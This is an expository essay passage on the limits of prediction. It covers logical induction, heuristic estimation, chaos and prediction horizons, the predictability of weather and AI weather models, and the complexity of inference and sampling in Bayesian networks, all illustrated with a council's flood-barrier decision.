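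These results have little bearing on the council's river. In both fluid constructions the flow is steady, so the velocity at each place never changes and is easy to predict, and only the path of a single particle is hard to predict. The fluid also moves in a curved space that the mathematicians designed for the purpose, and the particle's starting point has to be exact. If each symbol of data takes up one base-3 digit of a coordinate, storing 73 symbols in a vessel a metre wide would require placing the particle to within about 10^−35 metres, roughly the Planck length. Jostling molecules would erase nearly all of the data.

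### Exact outputs and relevant properties

All these results are about computing exact outputs with a method that works for arbitrary starting states or arbitrary programs. In a LessWrong argument about AIXI, participants disagreed about whether an intelligent agent needs to do that. One held that intelligence is simulation, and that a smarter agent would simulate the world in ever finer detail. A programmer replied that an agent almost never needs to know everything a program will do. Someone buying a chess program cares whether it makes legal moves and wins, and a bank cares whether its software can create money out of nothing.

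The advocate of simulation answered that no general program can predict the output of an arbitrary program faster than running it, since that would contradict theorems of complexity theory. The programmer agreed, but denied that agents must therefore simulate each other. As an example, the programmer posted a short program for adding up a list of numbers, which nobody had ever run, and offered 10 dollars for an input that would break it. Another reader found one, apparently a circular list, which has no end. The programmer and the reader had both worked out what the program would do by reasoning about it.

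The programmer seems right that the theorem doesn't show that any particular program has to be run. But part of the argument applies only to things people design, because programmers choose programs they can understand, and nobody chose the river for that reason. The advocate of simulation also had a fair point about effort, since proving that an aeroplane will fly safely in all conditions can be much harder than simulating it in one.

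A single property can be harder to predict than the whole state. In Conway's Game of Life, computing the exact pattern after 1,000 steps takes 1,000 updates, but no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. Other automata become easy to predict after a long irregular phase. In Langton's ant, an imaginary ant walks around a grid, turning left or right according to the colour of each square and then changing the colour. Zwirn describes how the ant wanders apparently at random for about 10,000 steps, then moves off in a straight line by repeating a pattern of 104 steps. Nobody has proved that this must happen, but anyone who sees the pattern start can find the ant's position a billion steps later by dividing by 104. Some apparently irreducible automata also become predictable when they are described more coarsely.

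### Guessing the result of a computation

An agent that lacks the resources to run a computation may still be able to assign probabilities to its result. Ordinary probability theory is little help, because the result follows logically from facts the agent already has. For instance, each decimal digit of π is fixed, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any statement about a digit's value.

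*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a reasoner whose probabilities are prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The traders are computer programs with limited time to decide what to buy and sell each day. The reasoner satisfies the logical induction criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

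Suppose the reasoner sees a new statement each day claiming that some extremely distant digit of π is a 7, and it keeps pricing shares in these statements at 20 cents. If the digits look random to anyone with limited time, about one in ten of the statements will be true, and a trader who keeps selling will make money without limit. The criterion rules this out, so the price must approach 10 cents. Similarly, if a program can quickly list a series of provable statements, the reasoner learns to give them probabilities close to 1 as they appear, even if their proofs are far too long for it to find in time.

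Logical induction describes what good guesses look like in the long run, but not how to make them with little computation. Its guarantees don't give a useful limit on how long the reasoner takes to learn, and the published algorithm is far too slow to use.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, is looking for ways to estimate quantities with less computation. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), by Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, starts from mathematicians' habit of assuming that two quantities are unrelated until somebody points out a connection, and then correcting the estimate. For example, about one in ln x of the numbers near x is prime. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, there would be about 6,250 pairs of primes below a million that differ by 2. But if x is odd, then so is x + 2, which makes it more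 likely to be prime. Correcting for this and for divisibility by other small primes raises the estimate to about 8,250. The true number is 8,169. Mathematicians can prove much less about such pairs, and have not even proved that there are infinitely many.

The same approach works on a circuit. Suppose four sluices A, B, C and D stand in a row, each fails with probability 1/2 independently of the others, and the town floods if any two neighbouring sluices fail. The circuit has three AND gates (A and B, B and C, C and D) whose outputs go into an OR gate. Each AND gate outputs 1 with probability 1/4. The probability that at least one of them does is the sum of their separate probabilities, minus the probability for each pair of gates that both output 1, plus the probability that all three do.

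If the gates were independent, each pair would have probability 1/16 and all three 1/64. The estimate would then be 3/4 − 3/16 + 1/64 = 37/64, or about 0.58.

Two of the pairs of gates share a sluice, however. The gate for A and B and the gate for B and C both give 1 only when A, B and C all fail, which has probability 1/8 rather than 1/16. The two gates that share C also have probability 1/8 of both giving 1. If we include these two connections but assume the three gates have no others, the probability that all three give 1 is 3/64. The estimate becomes 3/4 − (1/8 + 1/8 + 1/16) + 3/64 = 31/64, or about 0.48. But all three gates give 1 only when all four sluices fail, which has probability 4/64, so the right answer is 32/64, or exactly 1/2. Listing the 16 cases confirms this, since two neighbours fail in eight of them.

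Estimates like this can compete with sampling, where we run the circuit on random inputs and count the results. Suppose instead that there are 100 sluices and each fails with probability 1%. Treating the 99 pairs of neighbours as independent gives a flood probability of 0.985%, and the exact figure is 0.976%. Sampling would need about a million runs for its typical error to be this small, because so few runs would contain a flood.

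But someone has to notice the connections that matter. Suppose there are only two sluices, each with a 1% chance of failing, and a flood happens only if both fail. If both fail exactly when their shared power supply does, the chance of a flood is 1%, but presuming independence gives 0.01%. Noticing only some of the connections can also make an estimate worse, so a person who chose which ones to point out could push it in either direction. Christiano, Neyman and Xu wanted a general procedure for combining all such arguments sensibly, but left finding one as an open problem.

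Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared the two approaches on small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They tried to estimate how often random inputs would make a model produce a particular very unlikely word. Fitting a simple probability distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolating from it worked better than ordinary random sampling. Importance sampling, which runs the model on inputs chosen to make the rare word more likely and then corrects for that choice, worked best.

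In late 2025 Neyman described ARC's main goal as beating sampling. This means that an estimate based on a network's structure should be at least as accurate as one from running the network on random inputs, given the same amount of computation. We don't yet know whether this is possible for trained networks. Predicting a river is harder in one respect, because its engineers don't have a complete description of the system.

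## Chaos and the horizon of prediction

The engineers' description of the river is incomplete, and a faster computer can't supply the missing information. In a chaotic system the problem gets worse over time, because small errors in the initial state grow exponentially.

An example separates a shortage of information from a shortage of computing power. Take a number between 0 and 1, written in binary, and at each step double it and drop the whole-number part. Doubling moves every digit one place to the left, so each step deletes the first digit after the point. Anyone who has all the digits can find the number's value after a billion steps by skipping the first billion digits, without working out the values in between. But someone who has only the first 50 digits runs out of them after 50 steps, and from then on the number could be anywhere between 0 and 1. That person needs more digits to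 predict any further, however much computing power they have. With Rule 110, by contrast, we can know the starting row exactly and still face a long calculation.

### The horizon formula

The Lyapunov exponent λ, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is the average rate at which a small error grows. An initial error δ becomes about δe^(λt) after time t, and a positive λ is the usual sign of chaos. If we can tolerate an error of at most Δ, our predictions are useful until δe^(λt) = Δ. Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

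t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

In the doubling example, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. With δ = 2^−50 and Δ = 1, the formula gives the expected 50 steps.

Because of the logarithm, better measurements extend the horizon only slightly. Making δ a million times smaller adds ln(1,000,000)/λ, or about 13.8/λ. If errors double every day, 1/λ is about 1.44 days, so the improvement adds about 20 days. Adding another 20 days would take another factor of a million. In a system that isn't chaotic, better measurements can help far more. For example, the error of a clock that runs slightly fast grows in proportion to time, so setting its rate a million times more precisely keeps it accurate for a million times as long.

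The formula is only approximate. Errors grow faster from some starting states than from others, and they stop growing once they are as large as the system's normal range of motion. Mistakes in the model and outside disturbances add new errors, which shortens the horizon.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, calculates the prediction horizon for a simplified pinball table. On this table, a ball bounces without friction between three round disks of radius R = 2 cm, separated by gaps of L = 5 cm.

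Two possible paths approach a disk in parallel, a tiny distance db apart. They hit the curved edge at slightly different places, separated by an angle dθ as seen from the disk's centre. A path that would pass the centre at a distance b hits the edge at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. So db = R cos θ dθ, and dθ is at least db/R. The bounce doubles the angle, so the paths leave at an angle of 2dθ to each other. After crossing the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2L dθ apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 2L/R, which is 5.

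An error of 10^−10 metres in the ball's position, about the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of a disk could miss it. If a camera located the ball to within a thousandth of a millimetre, the prediction would last about six bounces. Measuring 10,000 times more precisely therefore only doubles the number of bounces that can be predicted.

Heninger argues that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes it impossible to locate the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. This seems mistaken. The principle limits how small the errors in position and velocity can be together, but these errors can be smaller for heavier objects. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, the starting error could be as small as about 10^−17 metres, which would allow a prediction of about 22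 bounces. Vibrating atoms in the ball and the disks would probably spoil the prediction sooner. But even if Heninger's smallest possible error is ten million times too large, correcting it adds only ten bounces, so his broader point still holds.

The calculation is less informative about how well anyone can play. Heninger notes that professionals catch the ball on the flippers and aim for ramps, which keeps it out of the chaotic region, so they don't need to predict its path there. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You can't predict a game of pinball* objected that unpredictable bounces therefore don't show that skill has a limit.

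### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The horizon formula puts no final limit on prediction, because t keeps growing, however slowly, as δ shrinks towards zero. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere could have such a limit, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones and spread to ever larger motions.

In a standard theory of turbulence, an error that spoils the forecast for eddies of one size goes on to spoil it for eddies twice as large, and each doubling takes about 1.6 times as long as the one before. If the last doubling, up to the largest weather systems, takes 5 days, the one before takes 3.1 days, the one before that 2.0 days, and so on. These times add up to only 13.5 days, even if the error starts in an infinitely small eddy. A forecaster who already had perfect measurements of everything larger than a thousandth the size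 of the largest systems could predict only about three hours further ahead by measuring the rest.

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, describe how tiny errors grew in later simulations. The errors grow fastest in storm clouds, where rising air releases heat as water condenses, and the pattern of clouds becomes completely different within 6 to 12 hours. The errors then spread outwards through waves in the air and grow until they affect the whole planet after about two weeks. Selz and Craig reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this process, which differs from ordinary sensitivity to the initial state. It hardly limits forecasts yet, because their initial errors are still too large and would have to fall to about a tenth of their present size before the butterfly effect became the main limit.

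The two-week figure predates Lorenz's argument. As Vonich and Hakim (2025) recount in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Jule Charney and colleagues found in 1966 that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and extrapolated a limit of about two weeks. In 2019 another group estimated that reducing initial errors to a tenth of their size would allow useful forecasts for about 15 days outside the tropics. Simulations detailed enough to include storm clouds gave limits of about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. All these limits come from models because nobody can rerun the real atmosphere with one small change.

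### Initial states fitted to a known future

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit. They looked for initial states from which GraphCast, a neural network that Google DeepMind trained on past weather, would make much better forecasts. They ran a forecast from a state in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physical model, and compared the forecast with the later weather in ERA5. Then they calculated how each number in the initial state had contributed to the error and adjusted the numbers to reduce it. They repeated this many times, gradually lengthening the forecast.

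They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The adjustments reduced the squared error ten days ahead by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted forecasts to 32 days of weather. These forecasts met a common standard for usefulness (a correlation of 0.6 between predicted and actual departures from normal) for 27.5 days, and some skill remained until day 33.

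Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method needs the later weather to find the initial state. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that such initial states exist. They also define the limit as the time after which adjusting the initial state no longer reduces the error, whereas earlier studies used the time for which two nearly identical states stay similar.

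Their argument still has some force because GraphCast's grid is too coarse to represent individual storm clouds. If errors at that scale ruin every forecast within two weeks, no initial state on such a grid should produce a useful 30-day forecast. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may affect large-scale weather only weakly.

However, a good fit can exist even when prediction is impossible. In the doubling example, suppose we record at each step whether the number is below one half. For any sequence of 50 coin tosses, some starting number reproduces the sequence exactly, because we can write the tosses into its first 50 binary digits. But we can only choose that number after seeing the tosses, so we couldn't have used it to predict them. GraphCast's initial state has millions of adjustable numbers, which could similarly record information about the later weather.

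Vonich and Hakim reply that these numbers amount to only 1.6% of the numbers in a 32-day forecast, and that their adjustments are about as large as typical errors in the initial state. The average adjustment also strengthens air circulation in the tropics, which other evidence suggests is too weak in ERA5. But adding only this average adjustment reduced the error by 1–2% over 30 days. Nearly all the improvement came from adjustments specific to each starting time, which are harder to check.

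Forecasts fitted only to the first 14 days remained better than the unadjusted ones until about day 30, which is some evidence that the fitted forecasts were realistic. But by day 14 they were much closer to the true weather than an ordinary forecast would be, so GraphCast was in effect making a new forecast from a fairly good starting point. The later improvement therefore doesn't show that the weather on day 30 was predictable from day 0.

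The adjustments may correct GraphCast's own mistakes instead of errors in the initial state. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a different neural network, the average improvement peaked on day four at 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast that day. Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data, so the adjustments probably transfer better than this test suggests.

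Their follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), strengthens this objection. They also left the initial state alone and adjusted GraphCast separately for each of 36 starting times. Over ten days this reduced the error by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the initial state. Even a change to GraphCast with only 1,536 adjustable numbers reduced the error on day ten by 71%. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that possible overfitting makes their earlier conclusion about a longer limit less certain.

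GraphCast may also understate how fast small errors grow. Selz and Craig tested six AI weather models, including GraphCast, with initial errors a thousandth of the usual size. None reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. In some, errors grew quickly only because of numerical noise, which could disappear when the model ran on a different kind of processor. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the missing effect to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They ran four official versions of Pangu-Weather, which advance the forecast by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. In the 1-hour version, small errors grew rapidly, much as in a physical model, and useful forecasts lasted 2.0 days instead of 9.3.

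Vonich and Hakim's fitted forecasts matched the actual weather, so the model's low sensitivity to errors can't fully explain the match. But they have not shown that anyone could find such initial states without knowing the weather that followed, and their later results weaken the case for a longer limit. The two-week limit is also an estimate, and could be wrong by a week or more.

### Predicting statistics instead of trajectories

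When the known digits run out in the doubling example, we can still predict that the number has a 50% chance of being below one half. For almost every starting number, repeated doubling gives values that are below one half about half the time over a long run. Forecasters can't predict whether it will rain in a particular town on 7 March next year, but records show how often it rains there in March.

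The council needs this second kind of prediction to decide whether to build the barrier, because the decision depends on how much the barrier would lower the chance of a flood, not on the date of any flood. The two-week limit therefore matters for deciding when to evacuate the town, but much less for deciding whether to build.

Some slow changes also remain predictable after the details are lost. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a model to predict only the slowly varying parts of the weather, between two weeks and two months ahead. It performed about as well as the leading physical forecasting system, and better on several measures in weeks five and six.

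A model that makes good short forecasts can still get the weather's statistics wrong over a longer run. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine AI weather models for a simulated year. Some runs produced absurdly large values, some drifted away from a realistic climate, and some lost the seasonal cycle.

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give two exceptions to the rule that the statistics of chaotic systems are predictable. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics themselves change unpredictably over time, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future ones. In multistable chaos, the statistics depend on where the system starts. For instance, a pinball table might have one group of closely spaced disks and another of widely spaced ones, and a tiny difference in the launch could decide which group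 the ball enters. Nobody could then predict how many times per second the ball would bounce. A forecaster who knew what fraction of launches lead to each group could still give the probability of each bounce rate, which may be all an agent needs to compare expected utilities.

### Chaos in the brain

Heninger and Johnson use chaos to argue that some predictions are impossible however intelligent the predictor is. They imagine a superintelligence that has unlimited memory and computing power but obeys the laws of physics. It still has to contend with imperfect instruments, theories that haven't been tested in every situation, and outside disturbances. Heat and quantum effects add errors that it can't remove. Chaos amplifies all of these, and more intelligence can at best extend the prediction horizon a little. This argument is sound for systems like the pinball table.

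They think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable, which would make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. They also argue that chaotic neurons would make it much harder to emulate a brain on an ordinary computer, because a simplified model of each neuron might not be good enough. But an emulation wouldn't have to follow the same path as the original brain, since even two exact copies of a chaotic brain would soon diverge.

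AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews evidence of chaos at scales from molecules to whole societies. Experiments and mathematical models show that single neurons can fire steadily, periodically or chaotically. In one small network of neurons from guinea pigs, errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. When experimenters flashed a light at the retinas of salamanders and people, the neurons' response repeated with every flash at low flash rates. Above 9 flashes a second it repeated every two flashes, above 12 every four, and above 15 it became chaotic.

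The evidence for whole brains is less clear. Researchers disagree about whether electrical recordings from the scalp during normal activity show chaos or just noise. They agree more about epileptic seizures, during which errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, but a seizure is not a normal state.

For atomic errors to make behaviour unpredictable, chaos would have to amplify them at every scale in between. If the brain averages out small errors at some scale, they never reach behaviour. Computers work this way, since each bit stays a clear 0 or 1 despite the jostling of atoms. AI Impacts admits that an unbroken chain of amplification is hard to show, but thinks that one probably exists in some part of the brain in some circumstances. It nevertheless concludes that nobody can completely predict or control a human brain and that the brain has no scale that always blocks small errors. The experiments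 it describes don't establish this stronger conclusion.

The page also says that a brain can be unpredictable over less than a second, even with the best possible knowledge of its state. This seems to confuse the time errors take to double with the prediction horizon. Even at the rate measured in seizures, a million times more precision would extend the horizon by 20 doublings, or 6 to 10 seconds.

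Chaos in neurons is thus well supported, but its effect on what people do is mostly conjecture. Someone can give the same answer to a question even if the neurons involved fire differently each time, and AI Impacts accepts that people can predict some behaviour long in advance. Chaos seems more likely to matter when someone has almost no preference between two options, such as two jobs. An observer's best prediction might then be a probability of about one half for each job.

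## Inference in a network of causes

A council could in principle calculate the probability of a flood from a table giving the probability of every joint state of the engineers' 100 yes-or-no variables, but the table would need about 10^30 entries, too many for anyone to fill in. A Bayesian network stores the same information in small tables, each covering one variable and the few others that directly influence it. This also makes probabilities quick to calculate in some networks, but in others an exact calculation is as hard as any counting problem in #P.

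### Local tables

A Bayesian network has an arrow to each variable from the variables that directly influence it, which we call its parents. The arrows never form a loop. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. To find the probability of a complete state of the network, we multiply one entry from each table:

P(x_1, …, x_n) = P(x_1 | parents of x_1) × … × P(x_n | parents of x_n)

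Suppose 100 gauges stand along the river. Each reads either high or normal, and its reading depends directly only on the next gauge upstream. The gauge furthest upstream needs one number, its probability of reading high. Every other gauge needs two, one for when its upstream neighbour is high and one for when it is normal. The whole chain needs 1 + 99 × 2 = 199 numbers.

This saving depends on an assumption. Once we know the reading at gauge 50, the readings further upstream must tell us nothing more about gauge 51. If they do, the network needs more arrows, and each extra yes-or-no parent doubles the size of a table. A gauge with 30 parents would need about a billion numbers. Arrows that run from causes to effects usually keep the number of parents small, though the same probabilities can also be stored with arrows that run the other way. (The direction matters more when we want the effect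 of an action.)

Inference in a compact network can still be slow, because the probability that the last gauge reads high is a sum over all the joint states of the other 99.

### Variable elimination

We can often do this sum without listing the states. One example is a chain of four events, in which heavy rain in the hills (R) can cause a high river (H), which can cause a flood (F), which can close the main road (C). Heavy rain has probability 0.2, and the other tables are as follows.

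| Event | Probability if the event before it happens | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| High river | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Flood | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Road closed | 0.9 | 0.05 |

The probability that the road closes is a sum over the eight combinations of R, H and F. Since P(C | F) doesn't depend on R or H, we can take it outside the sums over them, and rearrange the whole expression as

P(C) = Σ_F P(C | F) Σ_H P(F | H) Σ_R P(H | R) P(R)

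We then work from the inside out. Summing over R gives the probability of a high river, 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, and we no longer need R. Summing over H gives the probability of a flood, 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.068. Summing over F gives the probability that the road closes, 0.068 × 0.9 + 0.932 × 0.05, or about 0.108.

This method is called variable elimination. Each step multiplies the tables that mention one variable, sums over that variable, and leaves a new table over the other variables in those tables. In a chain of yes-or-no variables, the new table has only two entries, so the calculation for the 100 gauges takes about 400 multiplications.

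The same method handles evidence. If we hear that the road is closed and want to know whether it rained in the hills, we keep R and eliminate H and F. The road closes with probability 0.206 if it rained and 0.083 if it didn't. Multiplying these by the probabilities of rain and no rain gives 0.041 and 0.067, so the probability of rain rises from 20% to 0.041/(0.041 + 0.067), or about 38%.

The order of elimination can greatly affect the size of the tables. Suppose heavy rain is the single parent of 30 streams, and we want to know whether a particular one is high. If we eliminate the rain first, the new table has to cover all 30 streams and has about a billion entries. If we eliminate the other 29 streams first, no table has more than four entries.

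### Gauges over many days

Some networks have no good order for eliminating variables. Suppose ten gauges report for ten days, and each reading depends on the same gauge the day before and on the next gauge upstream that day. The network is a grid of 100 binary variables, and specifying it takes only 361 numbers because no variable has more than two parents.

We first eliminate the top gauge on day 1. It influences the second gauge that day and the top gauge on day 2, so eliminating it leaves a table over those two. Eliminating the second gauge on day 1 leaves a table over three variables, and the table keeps growing as we move downstream. Once we have eliminated all of day 1, the table covers the ten gauges on day 2 and has 2^10 = 1,024 entries. We can't split it into smaller tables, because the gauges on day 2 are related through what happened on day 1. Eliminating each later day replaces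 this table with another of the same size.

That is still easy for a computer, which needs a few hundred thousand multiplications for the whole grid. But exact inference becomes infeasible as the grid grows in both directions. Thirty gauges over 30 days would need tables with about a billion entries, and 100 gauges over 100 days would need tables with 2^100. If the grid is large in only one direction, the tables stay small. Ten gauges over 1,000 days need tables no larger than before, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of days. We could follow 100 gauges over five days by eliminating the readings gauge by gauge, which needs tables with about 32 entries.

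### Treewidth

Treewidth measures how large the tables must become under the best elimination order. To find it, we first build the moralised graph by linking every pair of variables that are parents of the same variable and ignoring the directions of the arrows. To eliminate a variable from this graph, we link all its remaining neighbours to each other and delete it. The new table has to cover these neighbours. The width of an order is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has when we delete it, and the treewidth w is the smallest width of any order.

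A chain has treewidth 1. A grid with ℓ rows and ℓ columns has treewidth ℓ (*Polynomial treewidth forces a large grid-like-minor*, 2008), and a network of n variables, all linked to one another, has treewidth n − 1. The network for a river system on a single day is almost a tree, because streams join but rarely split. If no more than two streams meet at any point, its treewidth is at most 2, and a weather variable that affects every gauge adds at most 1.

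With yes-or-no variables, elimination in the best order takes about n × 2^(w+1) operations, often written as n·exp(O(w)). The time is proportional to the size of the network but exponential in its treewidth. Most software uses a related method, the junction-tree algorithm, which organises the tables to find the probability of every variable at once. This method needs a good elimination order. Finding the best one is NP-hard, but simple rules of thumb often find one that is good enough.

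Memory may be as much of an obstacle as time. *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (Bodlaender, Donselaar and Kwisthout, 2022) gives evidence, based on a recent conjecture, that deterministic inference algorithms need memory that grows exponentially with treewidth. Going through the joint states one at a time would use little memory but take time exponential in the number of variables, even on a chain.

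According to *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, 2010), network engineers often try to keep treewidth low by limiting how many parents each variable has. This isn't always enough, because the treewidth of the grid of gauges can be arbitrarily large even though no variable has more than two parents.

### Exact inference is NP-hard and #P-hard

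Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the proof works because a network can encode a satisfiability problem.

A network of causes can represent a formula with 100 yes-or-no variables and 400 clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold, such as "x_3 is true, x_8 is false or x_20 is true". Each of the formula's variables is a fair coin toss with no parents. Each clause gets its own variable, which has the clause's three variables as parents and is true exactly when the clause holds. A chain of AND variables then joins the clauses. The first is true if clauses 1 and 2 both hold, the next is true if the first is true and clause 3 holds, and so on, so the last is true exactly when the whole formula is. Specifying this network takes only about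 4,900 numbers.

If k settings of the coins satisfy the formula, the last variable is true with probability k/2^100. An algorithm that could tell whether this probability is above zero could solve satisfiability, which gives Cooper's result. An algorithm that calculated the probability exactly would also give k, the number of solutions. Dan Roth used this in 1996 to show that exact inference is #P-hard.

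These are worst-case results, so the council's own network might still be easy.

### Whether high treewidth is always a problem

Low treewidth is enough to make exact inference fast, but the proofs by Cooper and Roth leave open whether it is necessary. In *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (2012, first presented in 2008), Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha argued that no other property of a graph, such as having few loops of a certain kind, could make inference fast when treewidth is high.

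They considered any sequence of graphs whose treewidth grows without limit, including the sequence that is easiest for the algorithm. They proved, under two assumptions, that no algorithm can handle every possible choice of tables on those graphs in time polynomial in the treewidth. This holds even if every variable is yes-or-no. (Their networks have no arrows, and their tables contain any non-negative numbers instead of conditional probabilities.)

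One assumption is that NP is not contained in P/poly, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time given a hint of polynomial length. The hint may depend on the size of the input but not on the input itself. The assumption means that such hints aren't enough to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. This is stronger than P ≠ NP, but most complexity theorists believe it.

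The other assumption is the grid-minor hypothesis. A graph contains a grid as a minor if we can produce the grid by deleting variables and links and by merging neighbours. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour had proved that every graph of high enough treewidth contains a g × g grid as a minor. The hypothesis is that a treewidth polynomial in g is high enough.

The proof starts from inference on planar graphs (those that can be drawn without crossing links), which is NP-hard. Any planar graph fits inside a moderately large grid, and by the hypothesis, that grid fits inside any graph whose treewidth is polynomially larger. We can therefore copy the hard problem into the larger graph. To do this, we merge neighbouring variables with tables that force them to be equal, and remove a link with a table that gives the same value to every combination. Finding the grid inside the larger graph might be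 hard, but its position depends only on the size of the problem, so the hint can supply it.

Mathematicians have since proved the grid-minor hypothesis, so Chandrasekaran and colleagues' conclusion now depends only on the assumption about P/poly. Chekuri and Chuzhoy (2013), in *Polynomial Bounds for the Grid-Minor Theorem*, showed that a treewidth polynomial in g is enough to guarantee a g × g grid minor, with an exponent of 98. Later work lowered the exponent to 36 and then 19, and Chuzhoy and Tan (2019), in *Towards Tight(er) Bounds for the Excluded Grid Theorem*, lowered it to 9. A preprint by Hajiaghayi (2026), *A Polynomial-Time Sixth-Power Excluded Grid Theorem*, claims an exponent of 6.

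The result doesn't show that the time must grow like 2^w. To get a definite rate, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that solving satisfiability with n variables and three conditions per clause takes at least c^n steps in the worst case, for some constant c above 1. This is stronger than P ≠ NP, since it also rules out algorithms that are slower than polynomial but faster than exponential. If the exponent in the grid theorem is r, inference takes at least about 2^(w^(1/(2r))) steps, ignoring constants. With r = 6, this bound reaches 2^10 only when the treewidth is 10^12. For planar graphs the bound is about 2^√w, which reaches 2^10 at a treewidth of 100.

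Kwisthout and colleagues proved a much stronger bound for Bayesian networks, also assuming the exponential time hypothesis. They showed how to turn any constraint problem, such as colouring a map so that neighbouring countries differ, into a Bayesian network whose treewidth is at most three higher. This let them apply a result that Dániel Marx had proved for constraint problems in 2007. No algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks can run in time s^k, where s is the size of the network, unless k grows at least roughly in proportion to w/log w. Variable elimination is therefore close to the best possible general method.

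But their proof needs variables that can take arbitrarily many values, and it doesn't rule out a faster algorithm for a special class of graphs. Both proofs also apply to worst-case tables. A network with high treewidth can still be easy because of the particular numbers in its tables. In the extreme case, if every gauge's table gave the same probabilities whatever the values of its parents, we could ignore the links altogether.

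### Sampling

An agent that can accept a small error can instead simulate the network many times. Each run starts with the variables that have no parents and draws a random value for each, using the probabilities in its table. It then draws values for their children, and continues until every variable has a value. The fraction of runs in which the town floods is an estimate of the probability of a flood. Max Henrion described this method, known as forward sampling or logic sampling, in the 1980s.

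With N runs, the chance that the estimate is wrong by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Setting this bound to 5% with ε = 0.01 gives N ≈ 18,400. The number of variables doesn't appear in the formula, so 18,400 runs are enough whether the network has ten variables or ten million, and whatever its treewidth. A larger network only makes each run take longer. Halving the error takes four times as many runs.

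Two batches of 18,400 runs each, one with the barrier and one without, would estimate how much the barrier reduces the chance of a flood to within 2 percentage points, with at least 90% confidence. The barrier is worth building if the reduction is more than 8 points, and the engineers expect at least 15, so this estimate may be precise enough for the council to decide.

This doesn't contradict the hardness proofs. If the formula with 100 variables has just one solution, the last AND variable is true with probability 2^−100. Sampling would almost certainly give an estimate of zero, which is accurate to within 0.01 but doesn't reveal whether a solution exists.

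The same problem arises whenever a rare event matters. Suppose a dam upstream has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, and its failure would do 20 billion pounds of damage. The expected loss is 200,000 pounds, but an error of 0.01 in the probability would change it by 200 million. A batch of 18,400 runs would probably contain no failures at all. The agent needs an error that is small relative to the probability itself. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, give a standard formula for this. To estimate a probability p to within a fraction ε of its value, with a chance δ of failing to do so, it is enough to use

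N = 4 ln(2/δ) / (pε²)

For the dam, estimating p to within 10% with 95% confidence takes about 150 million runs. The formula also requires some idea of p, the quantity we are trying to find. We could use a lower limit on p instead, but a limit that is easy to calculate may be so low that it leads to exponentially many unnecessary runs. Cooper's result shows that even deciding whether p is above zero is NP-hard.

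### Unlikely evidence

Estimating ordinary probabilities can also take a lot of computation when we have evidence to account for. The simplest method is rejection sampling, which discards every run that disagrees with what we have observed. If the evidence has a probability of one in a million, we keep only about one run in a million, so collecting 18,400 usable runs takes about 18.4 billion runs in total.

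Even ordinary evidence can be this unlikely. If 20 independent gauges each read high or normal with equal probability, any particular set of readings has a probability of about one in a million. Each extra gauge halves the fraction of simulations that match the readings, so an agent that observes more of the world has to discard more of its simulations.

Likelihood weighting avoids throwing runs away. It fixes the observed variables at their observed values and draws only the others. It then weights each run by the probability of the observations in the circumstances the run produced. This works well if the weights are similar. But if a gauge shows a level that the river can reach only when the dam has failed, every run in which the dam holds has weight zero, and the dam holds in nearly all runs.

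A third method, Gibbs sampling, starts from a state that agrees with the evidence and repeatedly redraws one variable at a time, given the current values of all the others. Over a long run, it visits each state in proportion to its probability. But it can move between states very slowly when variables depend strongly on each other. If two neighbouring gauges disagree only once in a million readings, a redraw of either gauge almost always matches the other, so it takes about a million redraws to get from both high to both normal.

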